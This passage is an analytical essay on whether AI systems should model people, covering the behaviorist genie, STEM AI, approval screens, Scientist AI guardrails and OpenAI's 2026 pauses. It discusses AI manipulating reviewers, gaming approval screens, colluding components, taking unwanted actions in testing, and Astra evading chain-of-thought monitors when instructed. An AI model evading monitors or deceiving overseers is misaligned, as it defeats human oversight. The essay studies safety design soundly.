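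To enforce the rules, developers would need a reliable way to detect when the genie is modelling a person or something people have partly affected, which in the transit example includes passenger numbers, land prices and the street plan. They might also need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test without loopholes that certifies that a computation is not a person. A simpler version of the genie uses only known algorithms and can't improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject before the genie may model it. Yudkowsky points out how much vigilance this would take if the genie tried to open a new subject involving people every second. At 30 seconds per check, those 86,400 daily requests would take 90 people working eight-hour shifts.

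Yudkowsky concedes that the restriction is "very severe" and rules out some obvious ways of teaching the system what people value. Developers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie, including keeping it open to correction. But he counts the restriction among the few that might make an AI system safer while leaving it able to achieve something very important.

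In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano wrote that the idea was too unlikely to matter to deserve attention before more urgent problems. He would be shocked if people gave up so much capability for safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a system would have a deep flaw that would cause trouble sooner or later anyway. Garrabrant's 2021 argument is a partial reply, because it relies only on the claim that thinking about people makes a system's misbehaviour harder to spot, not that it causes the misbehaviour. It doesn't address the objection about lost capability.

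The genie's rules don't forbid an approval screen, because they govern what the genie models, and the screen would be a separate system. Sending the screen's scores back to the genie could break them, though. The scores depend on what people like, so a genie that learned to predict them would be modelling something that people affect, which counts as modelling people under the rules. The screen would also need its own protection against mind crime, since simulating a person in detail carries the same risk on a separate computer.

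### STEM AI

Hubinger's overview includes a simpler proposal called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to check that it isn't modelling anything else. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits of avoiding human models, and he expects that a model that hasn't learned human behaviour in detail would be much less able to trick people.

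The proposal permits work such as theorem proving, protein folding and nanotechnology. It forbids more than the behaviorist genie does, because it has no approved list of simple human models and the AI should consider nothing outside its technical problems. A STEM AI would be allowed to calculate the ventilation for the city's tunnels and the loads on its bridges, but not to forecast where residents will want to travel.

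Hubinger acknowledges that the best possible STEM AI would probably still come into conflict with people, because some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Training it only on technical problems doesn't fully prevent this, since a model that thinks only about those problems could still create models that think about other things. Developers would have to stop the model from running its own optimisation, or ensure that any such optimisation is limited to the immediate task. Hubinger hopes that both would be easier without human models, because modelling an agent makes a model more likely to become one.

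Hubinger also says that STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't help with research on aligning AI with human values, because its safety depends on not modelling people. It might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build but no safer. He suggests directing it towards technology that could help with alignment, such as whole brain emulation, but is unsure whether this would work. But he thinks that STEM AI, through purely technical advances, could bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI. Developers who mainly want those benefits may lose little by accepting the restriction.

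An approval screen could check a STEM AI's finished designs without breaking the STEM AI's rules. But if developers used the screen's scores in training, the AI would no longer be learning only from technical problems, and it would learn something about its judges from the scores.

A more recent proposal restricts what a system does instead of what it models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which forms theories to explain the data it observes and uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. It has no persistent goals or awareness of its own situation, and its only actions are these estimates. The design allows it to model people, so a small Scientist AI could serve as an approval predictor by estimating the probability that reviewers will approve a plan.

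Scientist AI therefore offers a way to keep human models while removing the goals that make them dangerous. This would address much of Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about bugs, as long as the system stays free of goals. The proposal considers how Scientist AI might acquire goals, either through deliberate modification or through unintended emergent behaviour. If that happened, overseers would face the difficulty Garrabrant describes, because the system would have legitimate reasons to model people.

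### Finding a use for a human-blind system

Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments aren't decisive, and they spend much of their post on the difficulties. The most basic is finding something useful to do with a system that doesn't model people. A system that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would still contain no information about what anyone values, and giving even a few people access to it wouldn't obviously lead to a future they want.

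Someone also has to turn a vague request such as "design a good transit system" into a specification that a system without human models can work from. People tend to leave things they care about out of explicit specifications, which is why Drexler wanted approval models. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how software could write the specification without modelling people, so people would have to write it. They also grant that information about humans may leak in anyway, since even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. Some tasks may also require copying parts of human thought that developers can't easily separate from information about human preferences.

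In 2021, Garrabrant was no more confident that systems without human models would be useful. He imagined using a STEM system to develop a technology such as reliable brain scanning, which people could then use to make further progress on AI safety. But he said he couldn't give a good story of this kind for present-day physics. He also regarded the approach as temporary, because human values have to shape the future at some point.

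*Thoughts on Human Models* recommends more modest steps than the behaviorist genie or STEM AI. Kumar and Garrabrant found that nearly all engineering work on AI safety assumed human models, and they wanted more work that didn't, such as methods for containing a system, measuring its side effects without reference to human opinion and making task-focused systems more useful. They also thought that some existing methods might work without human models if an algorithm, rather than a person, supplied the feedback. And they suggested steering AI research towards approaches less likely to produce human models by default, such as training in virtual environments instead of on human text and video, but developers of language models have since trained them on human text.

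They advise anyone designing an AI system to decide early whether it will model people. They argue that designers should build human models very well if such models are a good idea, and otherwise not build them at all. A generator with a crude model of its reviewers would be a poor compromise, because it might learn which presentations reviewers like without learning what they need from a transit system.

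## The case for accepting human models and overseeing them

Rohin Shah agrees with much of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning about the dangers of human models, but he expects advanced AI systems to contain them and thinks safety researchers should work out how to deal with them. In a reply to the 2019 post, he argued that a system without human models would be much less useful and that developers could accept the loss only in unusual circumstances.

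### How much a useful system has to know

Shah argues that an AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, so someone has to supply enough information to pick out the behaviour people want. He measures this information in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities.

Suppose a transit design is defined by 40 yes-or-no choices, and the city would be happy with 1,024 of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible designs. Narrowing a trillion designs to 1,024 takes 30 bits of information. Physics and engineering might supply 12 of these by ruling out bridges that would collapse and trains that wouldn't fit their tunnels. The city's brief, with its budget, number of stations and opening date, might supply another 6. That leaves about four million designs, of which one in 4,096 is acceptable. The missing 12 bits concern what residents care about, such as the market hall, the cemetery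 and the lighting on the platforms. A generator without them can meet every stated requirement and still have almost no chance of producing a design the city wants.

People could supply the missing bits by sorting through the generator's output, but they would have to review about 4,000 designs to find a good one, and the city's reviewers have time for ten. A longer brief would help only as far as its writers could foresee what to include.

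The system also has to give each piece of information the right weight. Shah thought the preference behind proposals to minimise an AI system's side effects, "other things equal, prefer the plan that changes less", conveyed a fairly small number of bits of information. He worried that a rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would stop the system from doing anything, because the system would be treating a mild preference as a complete instruction. For example, the transit plan with the smallest impact is to build nothing. He was more hopeful about software that infers preferences from the present state of the world. If a road bends around a cemetery, earlier planners probably wanted to protect the cemetery. The software can use evidence like this to distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones, and can weigh it against other evidence.

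Shah concludes that a system with a good idea of the desired behaviour must understand people very well, even if nobody deliberately gave it a human model. This step is less certain than the counting. A rule against building through the cemetery contains information about residents' wishes, but it doesn't reveal which appendices the reviewers skip. A generator given only the 12 missing bits for this city could identify what to build but would have little information about how to deceive anyone. The conclusion is stronger for open-ended work, where nobody can list the relevant wishes in advance and the system has to predict them from a general understanding of people. Transit is a fairly easy case, because reliability and travel time measure much of what passengers want.

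Some safety research, such as work on containing a system or interrupting it safely, seems to do without human models. Shah says this is only because the research tries to show that a system is safe, not that it is useful. To be useful, a contained generator still needs to find out what the city wants. He says tools that work from formal specifications may be an exception, but he expects their usefulness to be limited.

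Another reader of the 2019 post went further and argued that almost every practical concept is implicitly human. Measures of side effects, for example, have to treat many physical states as equivalent, and which differences they ignore usually depends on what people value. A "delay" is a useful category only because passengers mind waiting. On this view, perhaps only quantum field theory is free of human content. Bensinger replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every human concept. Using the word "delay", for example, does not make a generator better at manipulating its reviewers. If a definition of "human-independent" leaves only fundamental physics, researchers should change the definition and return to the concrete dangers that worried them.

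The critic answered that the trade-off remains under any definition, and Bensinger agreed that it was the central difficulty. The critic also suggested that strong pressure to reduce human modelling might produce systems that do less of it, but in implicit ways that are hard to inspect. That possibility favours Shah's position, because developers who expect a human model can look for it and plan around it, which they may not do if they believe they have removed it.

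### Whether developers can accept weaker systems

Shah thinks building AI systems without human models is probably technically possible. But he doubts the strategy, because it works only if nobody builds the most useful systems until someone has solved the problems with human models. Very strong global coordination could achieve this, but he assumed that Kumar and Garrabrant had something else in mind.

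The other route Shah considered depends on a single developer suddenly getting far ahead. It could use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action that changes the world enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Shah argued that research on avoiding human models would do little for this developer after the act, because it could then take its time. Before the act, the AI would have to help its developers gain control of the world without considering how society would respond, since that requires a human model. People would therefore have to devise the plan, and the AI could contribute only a narrow advantage, such as a powerful new technology. Shah found this particularly hard to imagine, but said he had no strong argument beyond intuition. In 2021 he was still betting against it, though 99% confidence seemed a bit too high to him.

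A defender of human-blind systems can reply that the first developers of very capable AI will be short of time and experience, so anything that makes their earliest systems easier to control is valuable. This is a good reason to want human-blind systems, but it doesn't explain why a company would build them while its competitors sold better products.

A reader of the transcript that Bensinger edited raised the same problem, asking what would lead AI companies to use any of these methods instead of whatever gives the best results fastest and most cheaply. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He imagined Garrabrant saying that the default outcome is doom, so any plan will include some hard step.

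Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about what developers would have done without any safety research. Garrabrant thought developers would simply have tried to solve problems, and that safety researchers had introduced much of the emphasis on people. Shah replied that developers would have adopted human feedback anyway, because it is so much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant agreed that Shah was probably right. Training on human comparisons has since become standard for language models, which supports Shah's view.

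Shah does favour steering AI towards tasks that need little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. A company can do that without making its physics system any worse.

### Feedback on results and on reasoning

Shah began the 2021 conversation by claiming that how much a system models people, on a scale from 0 to 10, depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. In his view, a physics system would score low even if people trained it. Garrabrant argued that feedback on reasoning carries information about the people who give it. In response, Shah softened his claim for physics, at least provisionally, and later said he hadn't appreciated this point when they started.

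He didn't conclude that developers should stop giving feedback on reasoning. They could have a computer score only the results, but then nothing in the training would check how the system reached them. Suppose the city trains its generator on simulated travel times, and the simulator mistakenly lets passengers board instantly. The generator can get an excellent score by planning stops of one second. Feedback on results strengthens whatever reasoning led to this design. An engineer who reads the reasoning can see that the plan depends on a faulty simulator and mark the plan down despite its score.

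The engineer's marks also carry information about the engineer. If tired engineers accept any step that cites a respected handbook, training will reward citations of the handbook, including irrelevant ones. Feedback on reasoning can therefore correct a system but also teach it how to get bad reasoning past its overseers.

Shah was confident that oversight would prevent manipulation, even if people didn't read every step. Developers could use adversarial training, searching for situations that make a system misbehave and training it not to. They could also inspect the network for concepts such as deception and check what the system would have done in other circumstances. Shah was fairly optimistic, with many caveats, that training would usually produce the behaviour developers intend.

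Garrabrant described a way to give feedback on reasoning that might reveal less about people. The overseers would follow strict procedures for breaking problems into parts, and the values would come from whoever used the finished system. He thought a physics system trained this way should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the human overseers. In the transit example, engineers might check each step against a published list of valid calculations and make no other comments. An audience member objected that information about the overseers would still leak through side channels. Garrabrant agreed that it would in theory, but thought developers might get something very useful before the leaks mattered. A fixed list would also miss any faulty reasoning that its writers hadn't anticipated.

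By the end, they agreed that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. Garrabrant still wanted work on both, partly because he thought human-blind systems were neglected. Shah was a little more interested in them than before, but he still wouldn't have put resources into them. He thought the oversight plan was more than 100 times as likely to work.

Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on how well oversight works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. An oversight programme with a 50% chance of halving that risk reduces it by 5 percentage points on average. A human-blind programme with a 0.5% chance of removing the risk entirely reduces it by 0.1 points on average, so oversight is 50 times as valuable. If oversight had only a 1% chance of success, however, the two programmes would be equally valuable. Garrabrant's case for more work on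 human-blind systems can also hold under fairly optimistic estimates of oversight, because an extra researcher may achieve more in a field where hardly anyone works.

### Human-blind systems at higher capability

For a system somewhat more capable than people, Shah thought STEM AI carried less risk than an overseen system that models people. At that level he mostly accepted the argument that an AI with little knowledge of people couldn't successfully turn against them.

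He was much more afraid of a STEM AI that was vastly more capable than people. If it had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly and then act against them, so its initial ignorance would protect them only until it had a reason to learn. Developers of an overseen system could at least hope that training had given it a real aim of helping them, but a STEM AI would have had no such training.

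Garrabrant saw STEM AI as a temporary measure. In his deliberately silly example, a STEM AI turns Jupiter into a supercomputer and invents brain scanning, which people could then use to run enormous numbers of simulated human advisers. He would trust these advisers more than an AI trained to approximate them. Shah agreed that the system didn't need to reach the highest possible intelligence and was content to leave some problems for later.

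This answer depends on developers stopping in time. They would need to know roughly when a STEM AI becomes capable enough to learn about people on its own, and then resist using a stronger version. Shah's strategic argument applies here too, since competitive pressure gives a company the same reason to keep improving a STEM AI as to give it a human model. But at the same level of capability, his own alternative relies on the hope that training has produced a helpful system. That hope is useful only if overseers can check it, so Garrabrant's doubts about detecting manipulation apply to Shah's alternative as well.

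### Oversight in practice at OpenAI

The large AI companies have taken an approach close to Shah's. They train language models on human text and human judgements, then rely on further training, monitoring and tests to keep the models' behaviour acceptable. OpenAI's documents from 2026 show what a developer expects from this approach and where it is running into difficulty.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences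 of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI presents the episode as support for releasing systems in stages and learning from what goes wrong. That reading is reasonable when the mistakes are recoverable and someone notices them. The episode also shows that passing the existing tests was weaker evidence of safety than the company needed.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and network controls, expand monitoring, and strengthen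 alignment training and the standards models must meet. It held back some larger runs for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead with the largest. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August.

These pauses bear on Shah's strategic argument because they show that a leading company will accept a delay for safety. But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently building models that know little about people. OpenAI used the time to improve its oversight of the models it already had, as we would expect if Shah's argument is right.

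Much of that oversight relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. Another model can read this text and flag signs of misconduct. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says this monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's own tests showed a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. The Stack reports that Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths when monitors had the full context.

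OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that the model can do this, but not that it tends to. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Better behaviour doesn't fully make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model breaks a rule in 200 of 10,000 tasks and monitors catch 90% of the violations, so they miss 20. A newer model breaks a rule in only 100 tasks, but monitors catch 60% of the violations, so they miss 40, twice as many as before. With weaker monitoring, the company also has to rely more on its tests of the model's behaviour, and in July it had found that such tests could miss new kinds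 of failure.

Competition could weaken monitoring further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried about the effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Shah's argument that developers won't accept weaker systems for safety's sake also applies to his own approach. If readable reasoning makes a model slower or less capable, companies have an incentive to give it up, just as they have an incentive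 to use human models.

OpenAI says it still aims to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but that the results also show the need for ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading what it writes. One option is interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, which Shah already counted as part of oversight. Interpretability tools for a model like Astra would face the difficulty Garrabrant described, because the model has good reasons to think about people in almost every conversation.

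## The compromise of a separate screening service

Garrabrant's difficulty arises when one system has both legitimate and harmful reasons to think about people. The compromise splits the work between two systems. The generator designs transit networks and contains as little information about people as possible, so overseers can treat any sign that it is modelling its reviewers as a warning. The approval screen contains a human model and only assesses finished designs.

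For the city, engineers would write a brief with measurable requirements. The generator, trained on physics, engineering and simulated traffic, would produce a thousand designs. Another program would put each design into a standard format. The screen would then assess them and send its results to the reviewers, but it would send nothing back to the generator.

Putting the human model in a separate program achieves little if the generator can query it freely. Isolation depends on what goes into the program, what comes out, what it stores, who may query it, and whether anyone optimises another system against it.

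### Input and output

Drexler expects the inner workings of deep-learning systems to remain hard to understand, so he looks for ways to control the systems from outside. Developers can decide what data a system receives in training and in use, and information missing from both will be missing from its outputs unless the system can infer it. What it can infer is limited. However much physics a system learned, it couldn't reconstruct a Wikipedia article without having been given any language. The same limit holds along a chain of systems, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages.

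The standard format limits how much information reaches the screen. A form with 40 yes-or-no entries carries at most 40 bits, while a proposal of 60,000 characters, at eight bits per character, has room for 480,000. The form therefore leaves little space for persuasive prose or a hidden message to the screen. The city can also train the screen on anonymous verdicts and not on reviewers' emails, so that the screen can't reveal which reviewer is afraid of losing their job. But flaws that have no entry on the form still go undetected, and restricting the training data makes the screen's predictions less accurate.

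The screen's output could be a bare pass, a detailed score or a written explanation. A list of ten designs chosen from a thousand, in no particular order, carries at most 78 bits. A 16-bit score for every design carries up to 16,000 bits, and written explanations would describe which arguments the reviewers accept. Short outputs reveal less about the reviewers, although even a bare verdict reveals something. They also make the screen's mistakes harder to find, since a reviewer can't check the reasons for a bare pass. The city could show explanations to the reviewers but not to anyone who works on the generator.

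A third verdict would help with doubtful cases. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) considers a screen that produces a range of probabilities of harm instead of a single estimate, then approves, abstains or defers according to the top of the range. A design with a harm estimate of 1% to 30% would go to a person, even if the midpoint looked tolerable.

### Memory and access

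Digital systems can perform a task without learning from it, so the city can use a fixed copy of the screen and reset it after each design. A screen that keeps nothing between designs can't accumulate information about a reviewer or carry out a plan that needs several designs. But the human model remains in the trained network, and some memory returns whenever the city retrains the screen on new verdicts. A screen without memory also can't detect that someone has submitted the same bad design 500 times with different pictures. A simple logging program outside the screen can detect this without a human model.

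Limits on access matter because a patient user can search for a variant that passes. Suppose the appeal of variants of the contractor's bad design follows a bell curve. The best of ten random variants will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. A quota of ten queries therefore gives the contractor about a third of the advantage that a million would.

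Records of who queries what can also help detect misuse. Drexler describes a system that organises food production. It would normally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. Similarly, the city's generator has no reason to query the approval screen, so any attempt to do so would deserve investigation. Neither quotas nor records stop an authorised employee from misusing the screen, and quotas don't limit the use of a stolen copy.

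### Optimisation against the screen

Under the remaining restriction, no one may train the generator on the screen's scores or let it revise and resubmit a rejected design. Otherwise, a generator that began with no information about people could learn by trial and error to exploit the screen's mistakes.

Ranking by score also applies selection pressure. In the earlier case where quality and surface appeal varied by the same amount, the top ten of a thousand designs are about 1.9 standard deviations above average in both. If the screen instead passes the higher-scoring half and the city draws ten of those at random, both figures fall to about 0.6. This rewards appeal less but also gives up a lot of quality, which makes sense if the generator can easily raise appeal. Ranking is safer with a human-blind generator, which can't aim at appeal, so the city may as well use it there.

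This boundary is hard to maintain over time. Suppose engineers build three versions of the generator and keep the one whose designs pass most often. They haven't trained the generator on the screen's scores, but they have still selected it for passing the screen. To avoid this, they would have to compare versions by some other measure, such as simulated delays.

### Supplying information about people from outside

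The screen must reject most of what a human-blind generator produces. In the earlier illustration of Shah's argument, only one in 4,096 designs that met the city's brief would satisfy residents. A thousand designs would have about a 22% chance of including an acceptable one. The generator would need about 41,000 designs to include ten, and at that scale the screen's errors become serious. If the screen passes every acceptable design and wrongly passes 1% of the rest, reviewers receive about 420 designs, of which ten are acceptable.

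The city can improve these odds by putting more into the brief. The brief in the earlier example was missing 12 bits of information. If people supply eight of them, one design in 16 is acceptable. A thousand designs then include about 62 good ones, and the same screen passes these and about nine bad ones. The compromise therefore works much better if the screen only has to catch the last few omissions.

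Drexler gives another reason to supply information from outside. He expects that a system will not develop a capability internally if it has access to an efficient resource that provides it during training, and if training penalises wasted computation. The system's use of that capability would then be visible as calls to an identifiable service. For example, a transit generator needs to estimate how many passengers will use each station. If a separate forecasting service supplies the estimates, the generator gains nothing by modelling commuters itself.

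Drexler's argument is about resources that a system can use during training. The ban on optimising against the approval screen rules out that use, so the argument doesn't show that a generator with a screen beside it won't need its own human model. If the generator were rewarded for approval but denied access to the screen, training would push it towards building its own predictor. The city therefore can't reward the generator for approval. The outside services should supply facts, such as passenger numbers, and opinions about the generator's designs should come only from the screen and the reviewers.

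### Collusion between components

A screen is useless if it passes the generator's bad designs on purpose. Drexler considers this danger among AI systems far more capable than people, some of which answer questions while others check the answers. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, can observe each other's actions, and can succeed even if some of them don't cooperate. It becomes difficult among many systems with different histories and objectives, especially if each makes a single decision without seeing most of what the others do, and one defector can expose the rest.

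Engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that make collusion difficult. Several competing systems propose better answers than one, and a varied set of critics finds more faults. Drexler argues that adding more components that nobody fully trusts can make a well-designed system safer. He doubts that superintelligent systems would cooperate just because they could infer each other's existence, since systems capable of that inference would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had the job of catching deception.

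The simplest form of the compromise has one generator and one screen, and Drexler thinks collusion is easier among a small number of systems. Several critics with different training would protect the city better. For example, one could test what happens when trains run late, another could check costs, and a third could predict approval.

The critics need the same diversity to guard against honest mistakes. Suppose five critics each have a 60% chance of finding the flaw in the interchange. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they all miss it 40% of the time, as one critic would. Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence, since Strimling and colleagues found correlated errors in language models from different companies.

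### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Scientist AI, the design without persistent goals described earlier, is the most fully worked-out proposal for a separate screen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using it as a guardrail that checks another system's actions before they take effect. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability is above a set limit.

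Suppose the city's rule is to avoid harming historic neighbourhoods, and a design runs a tunnel under one. The rule could be read as forbidding only demolition, or as also forbidding vibration that cracks plaster, which the tunnel has a 30% chance of causing. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail rejects the design. An approval predictor might pass it if most reviewers would think only of demolition. The guardrail estimates harm instead of approval, but it still needs a human model to work out what people could reasonably mean by the rule.

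*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should train such a system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the non-profit LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI. The paper traces hidden goals in current AI systems partly to imitation of human text and partly to training on people's ratings.

Their alternative, called the Predictor, learns from statements labelled with their source. The data would record that a newspaper claimed residents welcome the new line, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether they really do. It trains on a fixed dataset, and each answer depends only on the current query. It never receives a reward for what happens after people use its predictions, but if people later observe the results, they can add them to the data for a future version as ordinary observations.

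The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

p₁ is the estimated probability of harm if the system releases the answer, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is the limit. Suppose releasing a recommendation to build a certain line carries a 2% risk of serious harm, and withholding it carries a 0.5% risk. The left side is then 1.4, which means release multiplies the odds of harm by about four. If α is 1, the system withholds the answer.

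Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training target about equally well, before training favours any of them. The other is the factor by which training could increase that share by accident. As an invented example, if one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training could multiply that share by 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but measures neither.

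The proof also covers less than a city would want from a screen. Even if its assumptions hold, it protects only against Predictors whose underestimates of harm fit together across many queries to bring about a bad outcome. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as failing to foresee the jammed interchange, nor does it cover deliberate misuse, adversarial queries or groups of interacting Predictors. The paper lists requirements for turning raw text into statements with sources, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

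LawZero's ban on rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers prevents a screen from learning to influence its users. A safe arrangement also needs the compromise's ban on optimising the generator against the screen, which prevents the generator from learning to get past it. The 2025 proposal would let the guardrail evaluate an agent during training and suggest changes to it, which could allow the agent to adapt to the guardrail's errors.

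*AI Safety* (2026) describes a deployment layer, separate from the Predictor, that compares the Predictor's forecasts with preset limits before an agent may, for example, install a software patch. This layer would suit the city well in the transit case because elected officials could set the limits in public and change them without retraining the human model.

### Safety classifiers beside language models

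AI companies already run simpler screens, called safety classifiers, beside their language models. A safety classifier is a separately trained model that checks users' requests, the main model's answers, or both, for forbidden content such as instructions for making weapons. If it flags something, the company's software can block the exchange. Its task is narrower than predicting approval, because the company decides in advance what to forbid.

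Even a narrow task is hard when the target is rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. Screening transit designs is easier in this respect, because bad designs are common and the city loses little when a good design is wrongly rejected if others are just as good.

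Running a classifier on every exchange also takes computing time, which a company can reduce by checking in two stages. For example, a small classifier that uses 1% as much computation as the main model might send 5% of exchanges to a larger classifier that uses 50% as much as the main model. Together they would add 3.5% to the computing bill, so separate screening is affordable in principle, even at a very large scale.

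But these systems lack most of the isolation that the compromise calls for. The separate classifier gives the company a second check on each exchange, but the main model still contains a detailed human model learned from human text. Every customer who sends the main model a request also queries the classifier indirectly.

### Copied and repurposed screens

Anyone who copies an approval screen can search it for whatever people will accept, without quotas or logs. The damage is hard to undo because, although the city can change its passwords after a theft, its reviewers will keep overlooking the same flaws and liking the same pictures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that users could use Scientist AI to write propaganda tailored to its audience. It adds that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and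 then carrying out the answers.

Even if nobody steals the screen, its owner could change its purpose. A later city government could use the same software to find the wording that makes a fare rise acceptable. Technical limits won't prevent this if the people who control them want the new use, so isolation also requires rules about who may change those limits and an outside body to enforce those rules.

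How much a thief gains depends on what the screen contains. Anyone with a good language model already has a rough predictor of public approval, so a stolen screen mostly adds local detail, such as the habits of this city's reviewers. The city can keep that detail out by training the screen on residents' approval of outcomes instead of reviewers' verdicts on proposals. It can also make the screen less useful to a thief by training a small model to copy only the transit judgements of a larger one, a method Drexler lists for limiting how much information a system holds.

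### Competition and shared origins

An integrated system that models residents while it designs could route a line around the market hall on its first attempt. The divided system would produce many designs that require demolishing the hall, and then reject them. It would also have to check an approved design again whenever engineers changed it. Companies that compete on speed and price have little reason to accept this, as Shah argued about human-blind systems in general.

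Drexler, however, points out that engineers can test a separate approval predictor on its own, without wondering whether a larger system with its own goals is behaving well only for the test. A city planning a railway it will use for a century might pay for that assurance, but the maker of a cheap planning app probably wouldn't.

Another difficulty is that, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a more capable system might find ways around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. This objection is hard to answer when the untrusted system is a general agent, but it is weaker against the compromise, because a generator with little information about people is poorly equipped to fool a screen, and a screen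 that predicts residents' reactions doesn't have to know how to design a tunnel.

That reply fails if the generator already contains a human model, as it usually does today. Developers often build both generators and screens by adapting a pretrained language model, sometimes the same one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself proposes adapting existing language models for its short-term guardrails. A generator built this way can estimate what the reviewers will like without querying the screen, so limiting the screen's output and access protects much less than it seems to. If the screen started from the same model, it may also share the generator's mistakes and accept a flawed argument for the same reason the generator produced it.

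The city could test for this by training a second network to predict reviewers' verdicts from the generator's internals, much as in Garrabrant's credit-scoring example. Drexler also suggests this method. If the predictions work even among designs of equal quality, the generator contains information about the reviewers' tastes. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Drexler's method assumes that the system isn't hiding anything.

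Bengio and colleagues avoid a shared origin by forbidding developers to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model. But this rule applies only to the screen. Scientist AI is meant to guard powerful agents of any kind, including ones that have learned a great deal about people, so its safety depends on a trustworthy screen. The compromise also needs a generator that is ignorant of people, which developers can't get by training the screen differently. They would have to build the generator without human text or find a way to remove what it has learned about people.

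## What a screened system learns from the screen's verdicts

A generator built without human text may still learn about people from a screen's verdicts on its designs, because each verdict depends partly on what reviewers like. Whether it does depends on how the city uses the verdicts. The city could use them only to discard bad designs, use them to choose the best design from a batch, or train the generator on them. The compromise rules out training, and counting the information in the verdicts helps explain why.

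### How much the verdicts reveal

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. If the screen passes a share p of the designs, the average number of bits per verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When half the designs pass, each verdict carries at most 1 bit of information. When one in a hundred passes, the limit averages 0.08 bits per verdict, because nearly every verdict is a predictable rejection. A million verdicts therefore carry at most a million bits, or about 81,000 at the lower pass rate. A million bits can store 125,000 characters of text, about twice the length of the 60,000-character proposal in the earlier example. Not all of this information would be about the reviewers, since verdicts also reflect the quality of the engineering.

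The screen also changes which designs people see. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

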